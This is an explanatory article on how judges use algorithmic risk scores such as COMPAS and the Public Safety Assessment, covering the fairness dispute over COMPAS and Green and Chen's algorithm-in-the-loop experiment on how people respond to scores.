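# Fairness when judges use risk scores: the algorithm-in-the-loop approach

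## Risk scores in court and the dispute over their bias

A risk score, or risk assessment, is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to have a bad outcome. In American criminal courts, that outcome is usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Court staff calculate the score from a defendant's record, and sometimes a questionnaire, and give it to a judge, who decides what happens to the defendant. The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen called this arrangement, in which an algorithm informs a person's decision, "algorithm-in-the-loop". From 2019, they argued that its fairness depends on the decisions people make with a score as well as on the score itself. The best-known public dispute about bias began in 2016 and concerned the score itself.

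### Between arrest and trial

After an arrest in the United States, months can pass before a trial or a guilty plea settles the case. The law presumes the defendant innocent during that time, so the court cannot yet punish them and can only decide how much liberty they keep.

*Pretrial Information Briefing* (Petis, 2026), a presentation for Hawaii's legislature, lists the options for handling defendants before trial. In minor cases, police issue a citation or summons. A judge can release a defendant on recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond, where the defendant owes money only after failing to appear. The judge can also attach conditions such as supervision. With money bail, or "cash bail", the defendant goes free only after paying or securing a sum. Under preventive detention, the defendant stays in jail and cannot pay to get out.

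Under money bail, a defendant whom the judge has formally agreed to release stays in jail if they can't pay. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2022) reported that more than 60 percent of inmates were in jail before trial because they could not afford bail. It linked pretrial detention to a higher chance of conviction, damage to employment and more reoffending.

R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems*, an October 2026 commentary from a free-market think tank, says restrictions before trial can be justified for two purposes, getting the defendant back to court and, where the facts support it, protecting the public. Both purposes compete with the defendant's liberty, which the Supreme Court has called "the norm", with detention before trial as the limited exception. Public safety is the more recent purpose. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, traces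 it to the 1970s and 1980s, when public concern about crime led many jurisdictions to tell judges to consider danger as well as flight. Congress did the same for federal courts in the Bail Reform Act of 1984, and by the mid-2000s at least 44 states had statutes naming community safety as a proper consideration. That change gave predictions of new arrests a much larger role in bail hearings.

States still differ a good deal. Illinois abolished money bail in its Pretrial Fairness Act and narrowed the range of defendants a judge may detain. Two years later, Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, found that the state's pretrial jail population was still lower than before the law but had risen since the law's first months. Petis counts only three states without cash bail and 33, besides Hawaii, that have expanded preventive detention.

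At sentencing, the judge chooses a punishment for a convicted defendant and considers the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk of another one. The prediction also extends beyond the end of the case. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia permit risk scores at sentencing as long as the sentence stays within accepted guidelines. In Wisconsin, corrections officials attached a score to the confidential report that judges receive before sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reports that judges there were supposed to use the score mainly to pick out candidates for probation or treatment, and that in theory a high score was no reason for a longer sentence.

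### How a score is built

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simple enough to calculate by hand, but its rules require courts to automate the calculation to avoid mistakes. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which trains and supports the courts that use it. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the researchers began with 960 candidate factors and kept the nine that predicted best. These are the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions (three separate factors), missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to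 incarceration. Staff take all of this from official records, and the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids them to use anything the defendant says in an interview.

The developers set the points for each factor by fitting a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much each factor raised the odds of the outcome. They then rounded the results to make scoring easier and the tool more portable, according to the researcher Christopher Lowenkamp in a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

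Suppose a 21-year-old is arrested for a nonviolent offense while another charge is pending, and has one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year. For the risk of a new arrest, the points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. The total is 7 out of a possible 13, which converts to 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If the defendant were 23, the score would be 4. The score for the risk of missing court doesn't depend on age. The defendant gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the recent missed date, and those 4 points convert to a score of 4. For the risk of a new violent arrest, the defendant gets 2 points, below the 4 needed to raise the "violence flag".

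The judge sees the three results separately, along with the answer for each factor. The results are predictions rather than advice about what to do. Local officials turn them into recommendations by writing a table called a Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to levels of supervision. Two counties can therefore attach different recommendations to identical scores, and judges in both can reject the recommendation.

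COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product from Northpointe. It uses answers to 137 questions, which staff ask the defendant or fill in from criminal records. Some questions have little to do with the charge, such as whether a parent ever went to jail or how many of the defendant's friends use illegal drugs. The questions do not include race, but Tim Brennan, who co-founded the company, told Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that accuracy falls without them. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10 for each kind of risk, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe did not publish the calculation, so a defendant with an 8 could not check the arithmetic as the 21-year-old above could.

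Courts were still expanding their use of such tools in 2025 and 2026. Petis counts 23 states besides Hawaii whose laws provide for pretrial risk assessment. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide. Nearly 150 counties and cities in 24 other states also use it, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA*, including Los Angeles County and, from 2026, Guilford County in North Carolina. Together these courts produce hundreds of thousands of PSA assessments a year.

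### Two ways for a score to be fair

A score is calibrated if, in every group compared, the share of people with a given score who have the bad outcome matches the share predicted. PSA and COMPAS scores are points on a scale, not percentages, so in practice researchers check whether people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in each group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the bad outcome whom the tool had classed as high risk.

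The same tool can be fair by one of the two measures and biased by the other. In this invented example, "high risk" means a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and "low risk" means a 20 percent chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Classed high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High risk and arrested again | 30 (60% of 50) | 12 (60% of 20) |
| Classed low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Low risk and arrested again | 10 (20% of 50) | 16 (20% of 80) |
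| Not arrested again | 60 | 72 |
| Not arrested again, but classed high risk | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% (20 of 60) | 11% (8 of 72) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, so a judge who reads "high risk" as a 60 percent chance of rearrest will be right about both groups. Yet among people who would not be arrested again, members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to be labeled high risk. The groups differ in their base rate, the share of members who are arrested again, which is 40 percent in A and 28 percent in B.

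### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. They had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records for the following two years. Judges there received the scores for pretrial release decisions. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 44.9 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23.5 percent (349 of 1,488). The opposite error, a low score for someone who did reoffend, was more common among white defendants (47.7 percent) than Black defendants (28.0 percent).

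Northpointe rejected the analysis. It argued that the proper test was whether a high score meant the same thing for both races, and COMPAS did well on that test. ProPublica's own tables supported this, since 63 percent of the Black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, and 59 percent of the white ones. Other researchers defended the tool on the closely related ground of calibration. Chouldechova examined the Broward data and found that both sides' figures were sound. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, but its error rates differed by race at every cutoff between low and high risk, including the higher one that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

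*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed that ProPublica's data set contained too many reoffenders relative to everyone else, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 percent when it should have been 36.2. This mistake affects the 63 and 59 percent figures but hardly changes the false positive rates, which concern only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. Both sides also counted arrests and charges rather than offenses, a limitation that correcting the data set does not remove. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can match the arrest figures in both groups and still overstate how much crime the more readily arrested group commits.

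Why both sides could be right is a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova ties the quantities together in one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the equation, FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labeled low-risk. Of everyone scored, a fraction p × (1 − FNR) are reoffenders labeled high-risk. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the fraction who were labeled high-risk but did not reoffend, and dividing by 1 − p gives their share of all non-reoffenders, which is the FPR. For group A in the table, this is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33 percent.

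Suppose a high-risk label means the same in two groups, so that PPV is equal, but the base rates differ. The first term then differs, so at least one of the two error rates must differ too. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. A designer could still equalise just the false positive rates, but only if the tool missed a larger share of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate.

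Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores with any number of levels. They considered calibration within each group and two balance conditions: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect, and all three can approximately hold only if one of those cases approximately holds. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimated risk by intuition would face the same conflict.

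Mathematics alone can't determine which kind of fairness a court should want. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the aim is to prevent as much violent crime as possible for a given level of detention, the best rule detains everyone above a single risk threshold. A rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a separate threshold for each race, for instance detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. In the Broward data, the loss in public safety from such a rule could be large. The paper analyzed detention decisions made automatically from the scores, but no court in the dispute worked that way.

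*Machine Bias* discusses only briefly how judges used COMPAS. Judge John Hurley, who oversaw most of Broward's pretrial release hearings, told the reporters that he had not relied on the scores for a couple of years. In Wisconsin, Judge James Babler looked at the scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, then threw out his plea deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Babler later cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given in the first place without COMPAS. In Broward, people with higher scores were jailed slightly longer before trial, but Angwin and colleagues did not attribute this to the judges, since people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond.

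ProPublica, Northpointe and the academics who joined the dispute all compared risk scores with later arrests to make their case. In their tables, a person with a medium or high score and no new arrest counts as a false positive, whether the judge sent them home the next morning or kept them in jail until trial.

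## Why a fair score does not guarantee fair decisions

A risk score can keep someone in jail only if a judge acts on it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) observed that computer scientists had studied bias in the scores at length but knew little about how judges responded to them.

### From the score to the decision

Their case for judging fairness by the decisions starts from the fact that the judge has the final say. The accuracy and fairness of the score itself are therefore, in their words, "of only indirect concern". The main question is whether judges decide more accurately and more fairly when they have the score.

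Another premise of the algorithm-in-the-loop approach is that people do not apply a score mechanically. Psychologists have documented both "automation bias", in which people follow an automated system without weighing the evidence against it, and "algorithm aversion", in which people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. The first tendency makes people rely on a score more and the second makes them rely on it less, so it is hard to predict how much weight a particular judge will give it.

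People also interpret new information in light of what they already believe. Studies of "ban-the-box" rules, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, found that the rules increased racial discrimination because employers overestimated how many Black applicants had a record. Green and Chen also cite a newspaper investigation which found that white judges in Florida sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants who had committed the same crime and had the same score under the state's sentencing formula. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, a guide to auditing medical predictions, calls this problem "human use bias". As a courtroom example, it cites an experiment using written case descriptions, in which risk information made judges less likely to jail affluent defendants and more likely to jail poor ones.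 Little of this evidence comes from real bail hearings, so how bail judges behave still needs to be studied.

If people respond to scores unevenly, the statistical properties of a score can't determine its effects. Calibration describes how scores relate to later arrests, not what a judge does with a defendant who scores 4. Two courts could use the same calibrated score and have very different racial gaps in detention. Morgan and Pass (2019) formally state an exception in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*. If the decision depends only on the score, equal error rates in the score carry over to the decisions, but judges also see the defendant, the charge and the file.

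Green and Chen conclude that testing the score is necessary but insufficient, and that researchers must also study the decision. New York City's release assessment illustrates the usual kind of test. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioral design organisation that worked on the project, the research team built a new version from more than 1.6 million cases and compared its false positive rates and how often it recommended release on recognizance across racial and ethnic groups. Both comparisons concern the tool's output. They do not show whether judges follow a recommendation of release equally often for each group. If judges follow it less often for some groups, their decisions could undo any fairness the designers achieved in the tool.

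### Human-in-the-loop and algorithm-in-the-loop

Computer scientists already used the term "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which an algorithm does the main work and people help where it is weak, for instance by labelling photos or correcting errors. Green and Chen reversed these roles in their algorithm-in-the-loop approach, in which a person does the main work and the algorithm helps with tasks people do poorly, such as finding patterns across thousands of old cases.

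An algorithm-in-the-loop system improves only when the person's decisions do, whereas better output from the algorithm is enough to improve a human-in-the-loop system. A more accurate score therefore makes an algorithm-in-the-loop system worse if it leads judges to worse decisions. Green and Chen also cite earlier research in which a seemingly inferior algorithm produced better outcomes when people received its output as advice.

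In policy debates, "human in the loop" usually means a requirement that a person review what an algorithm produces. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this requirement as American policymakers' default safeguard. Courts that use risk scores have always met it, since a judge makes every decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that policymakers assume, without examining the assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. On this view, a judge's presence is not evidence of fairness, because how the judge uses the score still needs to be tested.

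Green and Chen argue that a risk score moves discretion elsewhere. Many supporters had hoped it would replace judges' discretion with objective predictions. The judge still decides what the score means, how heavily to rely on it and when to set it aside. The local officials who write the Release Conditions Matrix used with the PSA also exercise discretion. Green and Chen cite the sentencing reforms of the 1980s as a precedent. Those reforms tried to standardise punishment, but discretion shifted to prosecutors, and a racially biased rise in excessive punishment followed.

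In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing because the score could give courts "more complete information", but barred judges from using it to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. Green and Chen ask why a court should then show judges the score at all. The ruling leaves each judge to work out how the score may inform a sentence without determining it.

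### A gap that does not come from the score

In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 defendants have the same distribution of scores. The court's policy recommends release for low scorers and detention for high scorers. Judges detain 80 percent of high scorers in each group, but they also detain 10 percent of low scorers in group A and 20 percent in group B, despite the recommendation to release them.

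| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 600 | 600 |
| High scores | 400 | 400 |
| High scorers detained | 320 | 320 |
| Low scorers detained | 60 | 120 |
| All detained | 380 (38%) | 440 (44%) |

The two groups have the same scores, and judges treat high scorers in both groups alike, so the six-point gap comes entirely from the 60 extra overrides in group B.

The score in this example can pass every test from the COMPAS dispute. Suppose that, if released, 60 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers in each group would be arrested again. The base rate is then 36 percent in both groups, the score is calibrated, and its false positive rate is 25 percent for each group. Now suppose that when judges choose whom to detain among people with the same score, they cannot tell who would be arrested again. They then detain 27.5 percent of the people in group A who would not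 have been arrested again, and 35 percent of those in group B.

The extra overrides could also be correct. Group B has 120 low scorers who would be arrested again, and judges override release for 120 people in that group. If these happened to be the same people, judges would detain only 20 percent of the group B members who would not be arrested again, a smaller share than in group A. The detention rates show that the judges' decisions caused the gap, but not whether those decisions were mistaken.

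### Formal models of a decision-maker with a score

The example assumes that judges treat the groups differently. Economists and computer scientists have also built models in which different treatment results from how a decision-maker reasons.

A common way to make a score fairer is to leave race out, as both COMPAS and the PSA do. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked what this achieves when the person using the prediction has mistaken beliefs. In their model, the decision-maker wants to estimate an outcome accurately but exaggerates how much two groups differ. They then see either one average for both groups or a separate average for each, and update their beliefs rationally.

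Suppose a judge believes that, among defendants with a certain record, 30 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B will miss court. The true figures are 27.5 and 32.5 percent, and the groups are equally large. A score that ignores group membership gives all these defendants a 30 percent risk. The judge expected an average of 37.5 percent and so lowers both estimates by 7.5 points, to 22.5 and 37.5 percent. The estimates are still 15 points apart, because a single average contains no information about the difference between the groups. Separate predictions for each group would correct the judge's estimates to the true figures, which are 5 points apart.

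These numbers assume that the predictions rest on so much data that the judge trusts them completely. With less data, the judge moves only part of the way. If δ is the gap the decision-maker expects and Δ is the true gap, separate predictions lead on average to a gap of

(σ²δ + ½nτ²Δ) / (σ² + ½nτ²)

Here n is the number of past cases used to make the predictions, σ² is the variance of individual outcomes, and τ² measures how unsure the decision-maker is about each group's average. The result lies between the belief and the truth and moves toward the truth as n grows. With a single prediction for both groups, the gap stays at δ no matter how much data there is.

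If a court instead applied the predictions automatically, the single prediction would produce no gap between people who differ only in group, and separate predictions would produce a gap of Δ. So leaving race out of a score removes this kind of disparity when decisions are automated but can preserve it when a biased person decides. Gillis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for large data sets and show that separate predictions also make the assisted decisions more accurate. The proof does not cover decision-makers whose beliefs are so fixed that no data could change them.

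The model shows that removing race from a score need not reduce disparity in the decisions, but this is not enough to justify putting race into bail scores. The model assumes unbiased data, and with arrest data, separate predictions for each group would pass any bias in policing on to the judge. It also deals only with mistaken beliefs, and a judge who wants to treat one group more harshly may not respond to better information. Gillis and colleagues also acknowledge that the law may forbid the use of a protected characteristic.

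Their preliminary experiment partly supports the theory. They asked 1,241 online participants to guess how well other people had done on a math test, using the average result of earlier test-takers as a guide. Women had done better than men. Participants who saw averages that combined the sexes rated women lower overall, and this gap disappeared among those who saw separate averages. But the gap arose because participants misunderstood how education and math performance were related for each sex, not because they rated women below men of the same age and education. Among men and women of similar age and education, separate averages widened the gap, this time in women's favor.

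Morgan and Pass show that a decision-maker can treat groups differently without holding any mistaken belief. Their decision-maker sees a person's score and group, knows what the score implies for each group, and chooses the action that best serves some goal. They prove that when the outcome is a yes or no, a score with equal error rates across groups can give the decision-maker almost no reason to consider group membership only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the available information separates the two outcomes perfectly.

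For example, take two groups of 800 people. In group A, 400 would be arrested again if released, and in group B, 200 would be. In both groups, a score labels 75 percent of the people who would be arrested again as high-risk, along with 25 percent of everyone else, so its error rates are equal. In group A, 300 of the 400 people labeled high-risk (75 percent) would be arrested again. In group B, 150 of the 300 people labeled high-risk (50 percent) would be. A judge who detains anyone with more than a 60 percent chance of rearrest therefore has a reason to detain people labeled high-risk in group A and release those with the same label in group B.

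If a judge ignores group membership, every high scorer appears to have a 64 percent chance of rearrest, so the judge detains all 700, including 300 people from group B whom the judge would have released with full information. A score whose labels meant the same thing in both groups would remove the temptation to consider group membership, but by Chouldechova's equation its error rates would differ between the groups. Redesigning the score this way therefore moves the conflict from the decision to the score without resolving it.

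### Comparison with judges who have no score

The most serious objection to Green and Chen's approach is that judges without scores are also biased and inconsistent. A score that fails some fairness test can still lead to fairer outcomes than before, so it may be worth using even if the resulting decisions are still unfair. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium, describes a hiring case in which a résumé-screening algorithm reduced discrimination against candidates with nontraditional backgrounds.

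There is good evidence that unaided human predictions are weak. Lin, Jung and colleagues (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020) repeated an experiment in which laypeople had matched an algorithm at predicting who would reoffend. People matched the algorithm again under similar conditions, but algorithms did better on three other data sets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn immediately whether each answer was right, and judges in bail hearings don't get immediate feedback either.

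*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied bail decisions using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so the study's main algorithm predicted that risk. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released then missed court.

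Leniency alone doesn't explain this. The study compared judges with similar caseloads and different release rates. If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did, the second-most-lenient fifth of judges would have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. The researchers also trained a second algorithm to predict what judges usually do with a given kind of defendant, and its choices led to better results than the judges' own. Whatever else influenced the judges in the courtroom seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

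Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy that releases defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. The policy could cut missed court dates by about 25 percent while detaining as many people as the judges did, or cut detention by about 42 percent with no increase in missed dates. These results rest partly on a guess, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. To address this selective labels problem, the study used the records of similar defendants whom judges had released. Even under its most pessimistic assumption about the people detained by the most lenient judges, 58 percent of the reduction in missed dates and 44 percent of the reduction in detention remained.

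Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes judges always follow the algorithm. They could not tell from their data whether judges would comply, so they calculated the effects of full compliance and wrote that only experimental pilots could reveal the actual effects. Overrides would shrink or increase the gains, depending on whether they were bad or good. Although no judge in the simulation made a decision with the algorithm's help, CCC describes it as suggesting that risk assessments "in conjunction with human decision making" would lower racial disparities.

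The algorithm also did not reduce racial disparity on its own. Under the basic policy, Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1 percent of the people in jail, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges' actual decisions, a difference the researchers considered very small given the sampling error. When they added a rule that capped each minority group's share of the jail population at its share of all defendants, the minority share fell, and there were still fewer missed court dates than under the judges' decisions. A policy could therefore pursue both aims if judges followed both the ranking and the cap.

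New York already gave the judges in the study a simple risk tool based on six questions, though they seem to have put only modest weight on it. The simulation therefore compares judges who could use a weak score as they pleased with a stronger score that nobody could override. The study's evidence on whether judges respond to such advice comes from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which half of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did, which shows that the guidelines had some influence, but compliance was far from complete.

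If human judgment is the weak point, a court could require judges to follow the score. Green and Chen take this idea seriously because the score in their experiment predicted better than people did, whether or not people saw the score. They resist it because of concerns about due process, because scores can build in discriminatory and punitive approaches to justice, and because relying on scores may hinder deeper reform. If judges followed COMPAS automatically, its unequal false positive rates would also lead directly to unequal detention of people who would not have reoffended. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's finding that fully replacing judges has "ambiguous effects" that depend on what the policymaker wants to achieve.

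The objection is right about the baseline. In the two-group example, judges using the score detain 38 percent of group A and 44 percent of group B, a gap of six points. If they previously detained 40 and 50 percent, that is an improvement, because the gap was ten points. If they previously detained 40 and 42 percent, the gap has tripled. But the baseline also consists of decisions, so the objection is no reason to go back to testing the score alone. A court needs to compare its judges' decisions with and without the score.

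The comparison also needs a measure that works for both people and algorithms. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on "unjustified" disparities, which are disparities between similarly qualified members of different groups, whether or not anyone intended them or considered group membership. For bail, the measure would compare defendants of similar risk. The 60 extra overrides in group B would then be an unjustified disparity unless those defendants really were riskier. The same standard would apply to the decisions judges made before they had a score.

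## Disparate interactions: the first experiment

A court cannot easily compare decisions made with and without a score, because a judge decides each case only once. Green and Chen avoided this problem with an online experiment in June 2018. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, they asked members of the public to estimate how risky real defendants were, and showed the score to only some participants. Before the experiment, they predicted that people who saw the score would still be less accurate than the score alone, would misjudge both their own accuracy and the score's, and would tend to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. They called this last pattern "disparate interactions".

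### How the experiment worked

The researchers first had to build a risk score. They started from a Justice Department data set on felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large counties, and kept the 47,141 Black or white defendants whom courts had released before trial. They knew the outcome for everyone in this sample, but it left out the people judges had detained. They counted a missed court date, a new arrest or both as a violation, and 29.8 percent of the defendants had one.

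The model used gradient boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees. It relied on five facts about each defendant: age, type of offense, number of earlier arrests, number of earlier convictions, and whether they had missed a court date before. Green and Chen left out race and gender. The score was about as accurate as COMPAS and the PSA, and it was calibrated for Black and white defendants at every level from 10 to 60 percent. Like COMPAS, it still had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants (7.0 versus 4.6 percent, with a cutoff of 50 percent).

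For the experiment, Green and Chen chose 500 of these defendants, 303 Black and 197 white. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn at random from the 500, and estimated each one's chance of a violation in steps of ten percentage points. The profiles gave the five facts in the model plus race and gender. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see the score as well. After removing people who failed simple checks of attention and comprehension, they had 13,850 estimates from 554 participants, 304 who saw the score and 250 who did not.

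Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. The reward for each estimate was

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the defendant did not violate the terms of release, an estimate of 0 percent earned the full reward of 1, an estimate of 50 percent earned 0.75, and an estimate of 100 percent earned nothing. Under this formula, people do best by reporting what they really think. Someone who believes the risk is 30 percent can expect an average reward of 0.79 for saying so, but only 0.70 for saying 0 percent.

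### The score helped, but people did worse than the score

Participants who did not see the risk score earned an average reward of 0.756, compared with 0.786 for those who did. The model's own predictions would have earned 0.807. False positive rates were 17.7 percent without the score, 14.8 percent with it and 10.1 percent for the model alone. Only 23.7 percent of the participants who saw the score earned a higher average reward than the model would have on their 25 cases.

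On this scale, even a constant guess earns a high reward. Because 29.8 percent of the 500 defendants had a violation, anyone who answered "30 percent" every time would have averaged about 0.791, slightly more than the participants who saw the risk score.

Seeing the score improved accuracy evenly across race. For both Black and white defendants, it closed about 59 percent of the gap between the unaided participants' average reward and the model's. But participants who saw the score had a false positive rate of 18.3 percent for Black defendants and 9.0 percent for white defendants.

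Participants tended to be less accurate the more confident they were. Their ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how it had performed on the cases they saw, but they had a fairly good idea of how much it had influenced them.

### Influence and deviation

To find out whether people responded to the score differently by race, Green and Chen used two measures. Influence is the distance people move from their unaided estimate toward the score:

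I = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here r is a defendant's risk score, c is the average estimate from people who did not see the score, and t is the average from people who did. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30 percent, the score is 50 percent, and people who see it say 42 percent. Their estimate is 12 points higher out of a possible 20, so the influence is 0.6. An influence of 0 means the score had no effect, and 1 means people adopted it completely. The measure is unstable when r and c are nearly equal, because the denominator is close to zero, so the researchers dropped 112 defendants whose r and c were less than five points apart.

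Average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment. The racial difference appeared only when the score was higher than the unaided estimate.

Deviation is a person's estimate minus the score they were shown. In the example, it is 42 − 50, or −8 points. A positive deviation means the person considered the defendant riskier than the score indicated.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
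|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was below the unaided estimate | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Influence when the score was above the unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average increase when the score was above | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Estimates above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Estimates equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Estimates below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| Average deviation | +2.4 points | −0.2 points |

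Green and Chen found that the score's influence was 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants, but the effect is modest in percentage points. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, the average difference was 11 points, so the extra influence raised estimates for Black defendants by 1.2 points more than for white defendants. When the score was lower, it reduced estimates by 14 points for both races.

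The two measures answer different questions, and a little algebra shows how they are related. Rearranging the formula for influence gives

t − r = (1 − I) × (c − r)

so the average deviation is whatever remains of people's original disagreement with the score. Suppose unaided participants place Black defendants 10 points above their scores and white defendants 5 points above. If influence is 0.6 for everyone, the deviations will be 4 points and 2 points. People would still be deviating upward more for Black defendants, yet the score would have cut the gap from 5 points to 2. The 30.0 and 22.0 percent in the table therefore show that people departed from a calibrated score unevenly. They can't show that people would have been fairer without it. Only the influence figures compare people with and without the score, and they are the weaker of the two results.

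### Counting a criminal record twice

Green and Chen next looked at which defendant traits predicted an upward deviation. They found five: being younger, facing a violent charge, having more prior arrests, having more convictions, and having missed court before. The model had already used all five to calculate the score.

This suggests that participants were counting the same information twice. For example, a participant might see a score of 40 percent, read that the defendant once missed a court date, and raise their estimate to 50. But the missed date had already raised the score. The same mistake happens in reverse when someone goes below the score because of a clean record that the score already reflects.

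Double counting can produce a racial gap even if the participant ignores race. In the experiment's sample, 33.0 percent of Black defendants and 19.3 percent of white defendants had missed court before. If a participant adds 10 points to the estimate for each of these defendants, the average estimate rises by 3.3 points for Black defendants and 1.9 points for white defendants. Double counting arrests and convictions would widen the gap, since Black defendants averaged 4.2 earlier arrests and 2.3 convictions, compared with 2.4 and 1.5 for white defendants.

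Once the analysis controlled for record and charge, the defendant's race had no statistically significant relationship with deviations. This part of the study therefore found no evidence of racial bias in the sense of participants treating Black and white defendants with the same record differently. But the gap came from differences in defendants' records, which the analysis held fixed. A Black defendant is more likely to have a long record, and so more likely to have it counted twice.

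A better test, and the one Jung and colleagues would use to decide whether the disparity is unjustified, is whether the extra points reflected extra risk. People who used the score made worse predictions than the score alone, so their departures from it were, on the whole, mistakes. If people mistakenly raise their predictions more often for one group because of facts already included in the score, the disparity fails that test. Participants' pay depended partly on recorded arrests, so those who thought police arrest Black people more readily would have had a reason to predict higher risk for Black defendants. This could explain the disparity, but Green and Chen considered it unlikely because no participant mentioned it when describing their approach in the exit survey.

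Race had a direct effect in the other analysis. When the score was above the unaided estimate, it had more influence if the defendant was Black, even after the researchers controlled for record and charge. It also had more influence if the defendant had more convictions. Hiding a defendant's race might reduce the direct effect, but it would not prevent double counting. The obvious remedy for double counting is to tell people which facts are already in the score.

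### How strong the evidence is

The gap in influence has a p-value of 0.02, meaning that if there were no true gap, chance would produce one at least this large about one time in fifty. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The difference of 1.2 points in the average increase has a p-value of 0.076, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Green and Chen obtained a p-value of 0.003 for this difference by treating every estimate as a separate observation. That overstates the certainty, because many of the estimates concern the same defendant or come from the same person. The gap in influence was significant only among defendants whose score was about 10 points above the unaided estimate.

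The racial gap in deviations is far too large to be a chance result of this kind. But as the algebra shows, it doesn't include a comparison with people who weren't shown a score.

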